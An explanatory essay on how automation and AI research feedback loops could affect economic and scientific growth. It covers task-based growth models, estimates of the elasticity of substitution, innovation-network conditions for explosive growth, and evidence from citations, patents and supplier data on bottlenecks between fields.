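To apply the model to the past, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate how far each one was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

The pair then estimated that machines in private business had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Most growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, total factor productivity (output per unit of all measured inputs combined) would have grown at least 87 percent less by 2023. Machines would still have improved, but the tasks left to people would have limited output.

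The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement, and Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimates also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the pair's February talk, attributed about half of past growth to automation. The general conclusion is easier to believe than the exact percentage, because a combine harvester would have added little to output if nobody had used it in place of farm workers.

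### A slow explosion

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both ordinary production and research, which raises output again.

The model has a slow version and a fast version. In the slow version, machines keep improving as they have across US business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. An infinite income means the model leaves out something, such as land or energy, that would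 become scarce first. In slides from May, Charles Jones gives an updated growth rate of 13 percent by 2040 for the fast version.

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 5 percent of them, infinitely productive machines on the other 95 percent raise output about 3.6 times at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, as in Baumol's result, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be half a percent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slower version of the model, the two outcomes are almost identical for the next 75 years, so slow growth today is weak evidence about whether a permanent bottleneck lies ahead.

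The model shows how weak links slow a feedback loop. But it has only one kind of research, which uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it cannot show what happens when mathematics speeds up and clinical trials do not.

### Objections to the pace and the elasticity

Peter McCluskey, in a July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees mainly about when machines will take over the remaining tasks. McCluskey expects economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the faster version of the model. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people may keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia at night. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030, robots will outperform people at whichever of these jobs growth requires. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would not reflect most of the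 effect of AI systems that can learn many tasks.

Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for patience, because more than twenty years have passed since driverless cars raced across the desert in 2005. His example is a fair warning about physical tasks, although most of those years came before today's general-purpose AI. Progress in mathematics during 2026 supports McCluskey's view of cognitive tasks but is weak evidence about robots.

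The ceiling formula works for any slow input, so the elasticity can still matter once human labour is no longer the weak link. McCluskey argues that it stops mattering at that point, but also expects other limits, such as energy, to remain after 2030. Replacing workers with robots changes what M stands for and probably lets it grow much faster, because factories can make more robots, but a laboratory full of robots would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

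Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, since real companies have a strong reason to work on the bottleneck. The best reply is that they always had this reason, because scarce inputs earn high returns. The historical data therefore already include the effects of past efforts to relieve bottlenecks, and US growth still stayed near 2 percent a year. But Coey could still be right that AI will make such efforts more successful than before. AI may also make it easier to find and combine earlier ideas, in which case φ would rise and the past would be a poor guide.

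Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate kind of labour. This would probably change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they can do. A digital worker is therefore a very productive machine, and it would remove the limit only if it could also do the remaining human tasks.

Another of Coey's objections matters more for laboratories. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, and a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. In practice, people and AI often work on a task together. Software that gets more information from each microscope image, or picks a more informative experiment, makes the same instrument time more productive. In the CES function for a research field, this increases M as well as R, which raises the ceiling. The camera and software behind the 2013 ribosome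 structure had this effect. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

### Estimates from inside research

Much of this depends on σ, and most of the evidence for its value comes from parts of the economy other than research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to one from another part of the economy. Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to research, because a researcher can change the question to suit the equipment, while a factory makes the same product repeatedly.

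Benjamin Jones reports that his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found complements in every one. The typical elasticity was about 0.5, which is why Jones often uses that value. But they estimated it from differences between the people who worked on each project, so it measures how collaborators' contributions combine. There is no strong reason to expect reasoning and microscope time to combine in the same way.

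Jones also argues from experience that a computer can solve in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. This makes an elasticity above 1 between calculation and the rest of economic research hard to believe. The comparison is too imprecise to separate 0.3 from 0.7, and there is no agreed measure of progress in economics.

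The most direct estimate of σ comes from AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) combined staff with computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by greatly increasing computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes, but if that ratio hardly changed, they are complements. The estimate of σ is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of computing power per employee to the logarithm of wages divided by the price of computing.

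The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the best current models instead of measuring raw computing power. As the models grew, each such experiment needed more computing power, and its price rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra reasoning is useless without extra experiments.

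Neither result is solid. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, and assumed that every company had always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently, which would make the inputs weak complements.

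The elasticity may not be constant. A LessWrong discussion, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes hypothetical AI companies whose only computer is a man with an abacus. With a low elasticity, the CES function would predict that modern chips could speed up their progress only about fourfold. That prediction is absurd, because people with modern chips would do a completely different kind of research. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the estimates, Whitfill agreed that σ may change over time and that this makes extrapolation risky. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* cites the instability of the estimates as a reason to consider other kinds of model as well.

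These results apply only partly to laboratory sciences. AI companies can rent more computing power at a market price, but beam time is often allocated by committees and has no price that reflects its scarcity, so Whitfill and Wu's method would not work there. Computing also gets cheaper quickly, and AI experiments don't involve growing cells or following patients.

The disagreement between the two estimates has a close parallel in medicine. AI researchers can save computing power by testing an idea on a small model, if the result holds for a large one. Drug researchers use tests on cells or mice in the same way. In both fields, reasoning can replace expensive experiments only to the extent that cheap ones predict their results. The elasticity therefore probably differs between diseases as well as between fields, and rises when someone develops a better test.

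Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the elasticity σ by experiment, varying the inputs to each research task and observing the outcome. A funder could try this by giving some laboratory groups twice as much AI help, others twice as much instrument time, and others both. In the 60 percent example with σ at 0.5, doubling reasoning alone multiplies output by 1.43, and doubling laboratory work alone multiplies it by 1.25. The product of those two gains is 1.79, but doubling both inputs multiplies output by exactly 2. If σ were above 1, the product of the separate gains would be more than 2.

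## How progress and delay spread through a network of fields

The elasticity of substitution describes how a shortage affects one field. To work out how faster progress in computer science affects chemistry, economists need a model with several fields, each with its own pace and its own influence on the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to study whether AI that does AI research would make growth accelerate without limit. They call it an innovation network because progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive.

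### Two fields that help each other

Suppose computer science and chemistry each grow as fast as their own research effort, plus a spillover of half the other field's growth rate. If research effort grows by 2 percent a year in both, each field grows by 4 percent a year, with 2 points from its own effort and 2 from the other field.

Then AI raises the growth of effort in computer science to 20 percent a year, while effort in chemistry still grows by 2 percent. Computer science ends up growing by 28 percent a year, which raises chemistry's growth to 16 percent. The extra 18 points of effort growth add 18 points to computer science's growth, which adds 9 to chemistry's, which adds another 4.5 to computer science's, and so on. The additions total 24 points for computer science and 12 for chemistry.

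Chemistry still holds computer science back. If effort grew by 20 percent a year in both fields, both would grow by 40 percent a year, so the lag in chemistry reduces computer science's growth by 12 percentage points. The lag slows computer science but does not cap its growth, which would still be 20 percent a year if chemistry stopped altogether.

These are long-run rates, and the fields take decades to reach them. The example comes from the equation

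g₁ = R₁ × A₂^γ₁ / A₁^β₁.

Here g₁ is the growth rate of computer science, R₁ is its research effort, A₁ is its stock of knowledge and A₂ is the stock of knowledge in chemistry. The exponent β₁ measures diminishing returns, or how much harder the next advance becomes as the field progresses, and γ₁ measures the spillover from chemistry. Chemistry has a matching equation. The example sets β to 1 and γ to one half in both equations.

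Ten years after effort in computer science starts to grow rapidly, that field's growth has risen from 4 to about 15 percent a year, but growth in chemistry has reached only 5 percent. After twenty years, computer science is growing at about 22 percent and chemistry at about 8 percent. Chemistry responds slowly because chemists benefit from the accumulated stock of computer science, which takes time to build up. Someone who compared the two fields after ten years might conclude that they hardly affect each other, although growth in chemistry will eventually quadruple.

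### When growth keeps accelerating

In this example growth settles at a new, higher rate. Two fields would instead keep accelerating each other if

β₁ × β₂ < γ₁ × γ₂,

which means that the two fields' diminishing returns, multiplied together, are smaller than their spillovers multiplied together. A 1 percent advance in chemistry eventually lets computer science advance by γ₁/β₁ percent. That in turn lets chemistry advance by γ₁/β₁ × γ₂/β₂ percent. In the example, this round trip returns only a quarter of the original advance, so the effect dies away. If the trip returned more than the original advance, every round would be larger than the one before.

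Because the two spillovers are multiplied together, a strong one in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. But if either is zero, there is no loop. For instance, drug developers may gain a lot from better mathematics, but progress in mathematics does not depend on new drugs. Medicine can therefore lag far behind mathematics without slowing it.

Larger networks contain many loops. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a general test, derived by Davidson and colleagues, for whether growth in such a network accelerates. The test uses a matrix, a square grid in which each number gives the percentage change in one field's pace of discovery when the stock of knowledge in that field or another grows by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which each pass through the network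 eventually multiplies a change, is greater than 1. In the example with computer science and chemistry, the eigenvalue is one half.

A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. A loop with links of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.1 has a strength of about 0.2. Loops without the weak link keep their full strength.

### The condition for a whole economy

Davidson and colleagues add a second kind of loop, a financial one. AI workers raise output, and companies spend part of the extra output on more computers, which run more AI workers. The effective amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the hardware is, and how much companies spend on it.

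Growth explodes if a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads, through all these channels together, to a further increase of more than 1 percent. In its simplest form, the condition is

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / w + f_Y > 1.

Each f is the share of people's current tasks that AI takes over. The subscripts stand for software research (S), hardware research (H), all other research (A) and the production of goods and services (Y). Each r is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research effort on it rises by 1 percent. The symbol w is the share of income that goes to labour. Dividing by w accounts for the extra buildings and machinery that a more productive economy accumulates.

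Davidson and colleagues took their figures for the returns to research from earlier studies of how much effort past progress had required. The table shows the approximate weights their results imply.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Weight in the condition | Share of tasks needed if AI takes over tasks only there |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |
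| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| All other research | About 0.5 | Not enough even at 100% |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |

If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to about 7.5, so the threshold is 1/7.5, or about 13 percent. Growth rises steeply as the share approaches that threshold. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI would have to take over only 8 percent of tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

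Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to pass it. If AI also takes over 5 percent of tasks in the other three sectors, the left side of the condition rises to about 1.3. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which was based on recent trends in AI, this combination led within six years to a singularity, the point where the model's output becomes infinite.

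The time until a singularity depends on how far the loop's strength exceeds the threshold of 1 and on the current growth rate. For a single loop with nothing else in the way, it is 1/(εg), where ε is the excess and g is the growth rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses, purely as an illustration, an excess of 0.39 and software that initially doubles in quality every four and a half months. The formula then gives about 17 months. It gives 14 years with a tenth of that excess, and 128 years with the full excess but initial growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the pace of the US economy. The simulation reaches a singularity so quickly largely because it starts from the pace of AI rather than that of the economy.

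### Hardware research as the strongest lever

Hardware research gets the largest weight because chips have improved so much relative to the effort put into them. Automating a given share of tasks in hardware research does far more to bring about explosive growth than automating the same share in the production of goods and services.

Past progress may not be a good guide to future returns, though. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a preliminary note based partly on then-unpublished mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, also begins with a return of about 5 for hardware. That figure covers all inputs to hardware research, including equipment. If thinking makes up 60 percent of them, the return to thinking alone is about 3. The note doubles this to about 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models. It then reduces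 the estimate to 4 because easy improvements run out, and lowers it further, without giving a final figure, because some experts believe current chip technology is approaching physical limits.

If hardware research had a weight of 3 instead of 5, AI would have to automate a third of the tasks in that field to pass the threshold through hardware research alone. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every field, the threshold would rise from 13 to 18 percent. That is still low, so this conclusion does not depend on the exact return to hardware research.

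The six-year result is more fragile. Forethought considers returns between 0.5 and 2 reasonable for software, but estimates for particular kinds of program range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers. If the return is 0.5, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere brings the left side of the condition to about 0.8, which is too low. For growth to explode, AI would have to take over nearly 8 percent of tasks elsewhere.

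Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, tried to measure how strong the software loop already is. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's best available models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. Its engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at roughly 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is too high, because it relies on the engineers' own impressions, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

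So the evidence suggests the loop was below the threshold on average over that period. This does not contradict the six-year simulation, which begins with AI already doing all software research.

### If AI labour cannot replace human labour

All the thresholds in the table assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. At that value, abundant AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour, and each doubling of AI labour raises research effort by the same percentage. Davidson and colleagues chose this value for simplicity and say that bottlenecks from tasks only people can do are an important part of the economics of AI. The falling share of US business income that goes to computers, described in the previous section, also suggests the true value is below 1.

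If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI workers have less and less effect because the remaining human tasks slow the work. A loop that starts above the threshold can then weaken until it falls below it, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". They find that growth can still explode, but only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking fast enough.

Under the previous section's formula, research output is S/n^(1/(1 − σ)), where S is the number of researchers and n is the share of tasks that still need them. If S stays the same, the formula implies that for output to grow at a given rate, n must shrink at (1 − σ) times that rate.

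Forethought cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Suppose the same value applies here, and research output is to triple every year, roughly as fast as AI companies' staff and computing power have grown recently. Then n has to be multiplied by 3^(−0.3), or 0.72, each year, which means machines would have to take over 28 percent of the remaining human tasks annually. If they start with half of all tasks, they would have to reach 95 percent in seven years. If σ is 0.5, they would have to take over 42 percent of the remaining tasks each year and reach 95 percent in just over four years.

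Past automation was much slower than this. People's share of tasks in US private business shrank by less than 2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, according to the ChatGPT-based estimates in the previous section. The right rate to assume for AI research might be much higher, since an AI company can install a new model in every office on the same day.

Tripling every year is also steady exponential growth. In an explosion the growth rate keeps rising, so machines have to take over the remaining tasks faster and faster. If people must always do some of those tasks, that acceleration eventually becomes impossible.

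### Adding disciplines and laboratories

The calibration divides research into only three sectors: software, hardware, and everything else. Mathematics, which AI has sped up enormously, therefore shares a sector with medicine. No sector has a separate stage for laboratory work or clinical trials.

This matters even for hardware research, the strongest lever, because engineers who design better chips need new materials and must test their designs in real silicon. Suppose hardware research has the same ceiling as the previous section's main example, so that making thinking almost free raises research effort to at most 2.5 times what it would have been. At a return of 5, chips would eventually be 2.5^5, or nearly 100, times better than otherwise, if physics allowed it, but growth in chip quality would then return to its old rate instead of exploding.

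Economists could adapt the model by giving each discipline its own equation, with its own diminishing returns and a spillover from every other discipline. With twenty disciplines, the model would have 380 spillovers, and citations and patents measure these only roughly. In each equation, a CES function with an elasticity of substitution below 1 would combine reasoning and laboratory work into research effort. Laboratory work would need its own equations, since instrument time might grow with budgets and progress in physics, while the number of patients with a rare disease might not grow at all.

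The example with computer science and chemistry shows how such a limit would spread. Suppose every result in chemistry needs an experiment, and the number of experiments grows by only 5 percent a year. Chemistry then grows by 5 percent instead of 16, and computer science by 22.5 percent instead of 28, even though computer scientists do no experiments. If the number of experiments grew by 10 percent a year, chemistry would grow by 10 percent and computer science by 25.

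Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula for two necessary processes, which can also describe thinking and experiments. If the two are done one after the other, a project with a year of each takes two years. At first, speeding up the thinking by 1 percent speeds up the whole project by about half a percent. Once thinking is ten times faster, the project takes 1.1 years, and another 1 percent improvement speeds it up by less than a tenth of a percent. Every loop that runs through the project weakens accordingly, so an acceleration can turn out to be what they call a "growth spurt".

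They also consider a loop that needs only a narrow set of abilities. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results quickly. That loop could keep accelerating while abilities needed elsewhere in the economy improve at an ordinary pace. Clinical trials would then limit medicine without slowing AI research, because AI researchers do not need the trial results.

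### Adding waiting time

Delays in the laboratory can also slow a loop. In the equations so far, a discovery helps other researchers as soon as someone makes it. In practice, they may have to wait for a training run to finish, a factory to open or a trial to end.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can rule out a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. A singularity is possible only if the generation time, the time taken to go once round the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. But if no round can take less than a month, only five fit.

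Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. In Li and colleagues' version of the loop with a fixed delay, growth becomes double exponential, meaning the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. A fixed delay of any length therefore prevents a singularity, but its length strongly affects the pace of growth. With the paper's illustrative figures, the logarithm eventually doubles about every 2.1 delays, which is roughly every six months for a three-month delay and every ten and a half years for a five-year delay.

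A long delay affects only the feedback loops that contain it. A company may finish several rounds of software improvements while a chip manufacturer is still building one factory. The model of Davidson and colleagues doesn't include such delays, so its estimate of a singularity in six years is optimistic even if every number in the calibration is right.

Adding researchers may not shorten the wait either. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, and no number of extra engineers can do all that in ten minutes. Better tools could help, such as a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once.

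Trammell therefore proposes that research effort is limited either by the supply of researchers and equipment or by the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the field as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot keep it rising forever.

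Nobody has measured which of these cases applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination raises that limit. A similar test in a robotic laboratory could vary the number of furnaces to show how many can run before the next useful experiment has to wait for the result of the last one.

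## What citations, patents and industry data show

To apply a network model to real disciplines, an economist needs to know how much each field gains from progress in the others, and how far abundant progress in one field can make up for a lack of it in another. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they use indirect evidence, such as the references in papers and patents and government tables of what industries buy from each other.

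### Trade between fields of science

A chemist who cites a statistics paper has presumably learned something from statistics. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2012) treats such citations as trade, in which a field exports knowledge when other fields cite it and imports knowledge when it cites them. The data come from Web of Science, a large database of journals that divides the sciences and social sciences into 221 subject categories. Articles published in 2009 cited work in those categories about 30 million times.

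| Subject category, 2009 | Exports | Imports | Exports divided by imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and internal medicine | 1,100,441 | 635,835 | 1.73 |
| Statistics and probability | 262,307 | 171,231 | 1.53 |
| Cell biology | 1,918,916 | 1,407,519 | 1.36 |
| Characterisation and testing of materials | 20,960 | 34,469 | 0.61 |
| Biology | 354,614 | 666,711 | 0.53 |
| Ethics | 12,833 | 25,144 | 0.51 |

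Most fields came close to balance. The average ratio was 0.95, and only a few categories were far above or below it.

The "Biology" category covers only journals that publish on biology in general, so its low ratio does not show that the life sciences as a whole are a net importer. Cell biology exports far more than it imports. General medicine probably ranks first partly because specialists in every branch of medicine read and cite its famous journals, such as *The Lancet*.

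Statistics best fits the idea of an upstream field, because scientists of all kinds use its methods. Yet its exports fell by 2.6 percent between 2007 and 2009, while citations in the whole database rose by 20.7 percent. Scientists probably didn't use less statistics in 2009. They may have stopped citing methods that every textbook contains, though two years is too short to tell. Growth in exports is just as hard to interpret. Exports from nanoscience rose by 168 percent over the same two years, but Yan and colleagues attribute this largely to a 77 percent rise in the number of nanoscience papers.

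The ratio also measures how balanced the citations between two fields are, not how much the fields need each other. If chemists and materials scientists each cite the other group a thousand times a year, their citations are balanced, whether the two groups could easily manage without each other or would both have to stop work.

### How patents follow earlier patents

Patents cite earlier patents, and each one has a date and a detailed classification, so economists can test whether progress in one technology comes before progress in the technologies that build on it. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr tested this on 1.8 million US patents filed between 1975 and 2004. They used citations up to 1994 to calculate how often patents in each technology cited patents in every other, and after how many years. From these patterns, they predicted how many patents each technology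 would produce from 1995 to 2004.

The prediction is a sum. Expected patenting in technology *j* in year *t* is

E(*j*, *t*) = Σ c(*j*, *k*, *a*) × P(*k*, *t* − *a*),

added up over every other technology *k* and every delay *a* from one to ten years. P is the number of patents in the upstream technology, and c is the rate at which *j* used to cite such patents after that delay. If every 100 electronics patents used to draw two citations from medical devices seven years later, then 1,000 electronics patents from 1990 add 20 to the figure expected for medical devices in 1997. The sum leaves out citations within a technology, although they make up the majority, because a field's past and future can move together for many other reasons.

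Across 36 broad technologies, expected patenting explained 55 percent of the variation in actual patenting, partly because large technologies tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each technology only with its own usual level and removed the ups and downs that all technologies shared, the share fell to 14 percent. But the relationship remained strong. When a technology's expected patenting was 10 percent above its usual level, its actual patenting was about 8 percent above. Among 353 narrower classes, the corresponding figure was 3 to 4 percent.

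For example, inventors of chemical coatings and inventors of nuclear and X-ray equipment patented at similar rates between 1975 and 1984. The nuclear and X-ray group took about a quarter of its outside ideas from electrical measuring and testing, while the coatings group took a similar share from a mixed group of other chemicals. Over the next decade, patenting grew much less in electrical measuring and testing than in those chemicals. After 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray equipment.

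Demand from downstream could produce a similar correlation, if customers who want more X-ray machines also want better meters. Citations between two technologies are rarely equal in both directions, which makes it possible to test for this. Growth in the technologies that a field cites predicted its patenting better than growth in the technologies that cite it. But the result depends on keeping at least some computer and communication technologies in the data.

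Most technologies draw on only a few others. The ten most important upstream classes had a clear effect and the rest had little. Few other technologies build on drugs, which lie near the edge of the network, while electrical devices and materials processing lie closer to the centre. On this evidence, a slump in drug patents would harm other technologies much less than a slump in electrical device patents.

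Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used US patents from 1836 to 2017 to forecast how fast each technology would grow, with and without information about the technologies it relies on. That information improved the forecasts by 28 percent on average when it included the related technologies' actual future growth, and by 20 percent when that growth also had to be forecast.

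This is good evidence that technologies depend on each other's progress, but we can learn little from it about bottlenecks. *Innovation Network* uses a sum in which a gain in one upstream technology can fully make up for a loss in another. This amounts to assuming that upstream technologies are perfect substitutes, in which case a slow one can never hold back the rest.

### Tracing medical advances by hand

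Citation counts give an essential source the same weight as one mentioned in passing. To avoid this, the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps asked experts which earlier work had been essential. In *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science* (1976), they started from ten major advances in heart and lung medicine. One was open-heart surgery, which required blood typing, drugs that prevent clotting, and a machine to replace the heart and lungs during the operation. Comroe and Dripps identified 529 key articles behind the ten advances and judged that 41 percent of these articles reported work with no clinical aim at the time.

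Advocates of basic research quoted that figure for decades. In *Basic research and health*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the exercise and concluded that the original method was not reliable or repeatable, because its results depended heavily on who chose the key articles. They developed a version based on citations and applied it to advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. They estimated that only 2 to 21 percent of the research behind those advances was basic.

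The evidence cannot resolve the difference between these results. The two teams studied different branches of medicine, and "basic" is a narrower category than "not clinically oriented". Experts may also remember a famous laboratory discovery more readily than twenty useful clinical papers. But a method that follows references will miss contributions that nobody cited, which probably include devices such as ventilators and blood-gas analysers.

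### What citations miss

A biologist who photographs proteins with an electron microscope normally names the camera in the methods section, but is much less likely to cite the semiconductor research that made it possible. Enzymes and antibodies often appear with only a supplier's name and a catalogue number, and beam time at a synchrotron may appear only in the acknowledgements. Citation counts can therefore make a biology paper look as if it depends almost entirely on other biology.

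Citation data have a serious flaw for studying bottlenecks. They record the movement of reusable ideas but largely leave out machine time, materials and tests, which are the supplies most likely to limit a downstream field. Materials characterisation and testing may be an example. Its purpose is to provide ways of measuring, yet it cites other fields far more than they cite it.

Old knowledge also drops out of citation counts. Crystallographers depend on the fact that crystals scatter X-rays, but few cite the physicists who discovered it in 1912. As more people rely on a field's contributions as standard equipment or common knowledge, the field can look less important by this measure.

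Citations can also suggest dependencies that don't exist. Scientists cite papers to be polite, to give background, or to disagree. Patent examiners add many of the references in patents, so the inventor may never have seen a cited invention.

The databases also add distortions. Yan and colleagues note that Web of Science favours English-language publications, covers journal articles, and indexes relatively many biomedical journals. If a journal belongs to several categories, its citations are counted in each.

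Data on purchases fill some of these gaps. When a manufacturer buys a camera or a chemical, the sale enters the national accounts whether or not anyone cites the research behind it. The accounts miss whatever researchers get without paying, including published theories and free use of a public machine. They also weight inputs by cost, so a cheap part counts for very little even if the product cannot work without it.

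### When an industry's suppliers improve at different speeds

In the late twentieth century, US makers of computers and electronics improved far faster than other suppliers, while productivity in the whole economy grew slowly. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) proposes that the imbalance among suppliers partly caused this slow growth. For example, a car maker with better engine software and safety sensors still needs better batteries, drivetrains and tyres.

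In their model, each industry improves in steps, and each step raises its productivity by a fixed percentage. How often the steps come depends on the technology of its suppliers:

rate of innovation = H(Σ share × h(A)).

A is a supplier's level of technology, and the share is that supplier's part of the industry's spending on supplies. Both h and H rise as their inputs rise, so progress by any supplier helps. The effect of uneven progress depends on whether h flattens out as A rises. For example, suppose h is the square root and an industry has two suppliers with equal shares. If both are at level 4, the sum in brackets is 2. If one is at level 1 and the other at level 7, their average level is still 4, but the sum falls to about 1.8, so uneven progress slows innovation. If h curved upwards instead, the most advanced suppliers would matter most and uneven progress would help.

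To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues replaced levels of technology with growth in total factor productivity. They reduced each industry's suppliers to two numbers. One is the suppliers' average growth. The other is the variance of their growth, which is the average squared distance from that average. An industry's own growth is then

growth = *b* × (average supplier growth) − *c* × (variance of supplier growth),

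plus terms for the ups and downs common to all industries and for whatever the equation leaves out.

They estimated this for 462 US manufacturing industries over six five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. In the basic version, *b* is 0.81 and *c* is 0.74. Suppose an industry buys equally from two groups of suppliers, one that grows by 10 percent over five years and one that grows by 30 percent. The variance is 0.01, so the industry grows about 0.7 percentage points less than if all its suppliers had grown by 20 percent. If the two groups grow by 0 and 40 percent, the loss is about 3 points, because doubling the gap quadruples the variance.

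Their preferred estimate is that doubling the variance goes with about 0.9 percentage points slower growth over five years, or a little under 0.2 points a year. That is still large for manufacturing, where the average industry's productivity grew by only 1.8 percent in five years. For a given average rate of supplier improvement, industries also did better when their slowest suppliers improved faster, and worse when their fastest suppliers pulled further ahead.

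The two coefficients imply a rough elasticity of substitution, σ, that can be compared with those economists use for labour and machines. If suppliers start level and combine through the CES function described earlier, growth is approximately the average plus *p*/2 times the variance, where *p* = (σ − 1)/σ. Dividing −0.74 by 0.81 puts *p*/2 at about −0.92, which makes σ about 0.35. A version of the regression that allows each industry its own trend gives 0.26. Both are close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. This is only a rough estimate, and it concerns suppliers' products, not reasoning and experiments.

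The equation also fails for suppliers that are very far ahead. With these coefficients, further growth by a supplier helps its customers only until it is about 54 percentage points ahead of the average over five years. Beyond that, the penalty for unevenness exceeds the direct benefit, so the equation implies that a better computer chip harms the firms that buy it. This is impossible in the model itself. The variance is an approximation that works for moderate gaps, and the computer industry may have been too far ahead for it in the 1990s.

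### Could something else explain the pattern?

An industry and its suppliers may prosper or struggle together for reasons other than bottlenecks. An oil shock, for example, could slow some suppliers more than others and also slow their customers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predicted the variance in productivity growth among US suppliers from growth in the same industries in France, Germany and Britain, which should not reflect purely American shocks. The estimated effect hardly changed, from −0.88 to −0.90 in the same sample, although the foreign figures were rather weak predictors. If uneven supplier growth and slow industry growth both simply followed a long trend, unevenness over the following five years might also predict slower industry growth now, but it did not.

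Price changes are another possible explanation, since an industry may use less of an input that has become relatively expensive. Adding suppliers' prices to the regression lowered the estimate by about a tenth and made it less precise.

A check on customers gave less support to the supply explanation. If a lack of good supplies is what slows an industry, uneven progress among its customers should have little effect. Yet industries whose customers progressed unevenly also grew more slowly. The effect shrank once the regression included suppliers, but it remained clear in the version with separate industry trends, at −0.53 compared with −0.63 for suppliers. Many industries buy from and sell to the same firms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Part of what looks like a supply bottleneck could have another cause.

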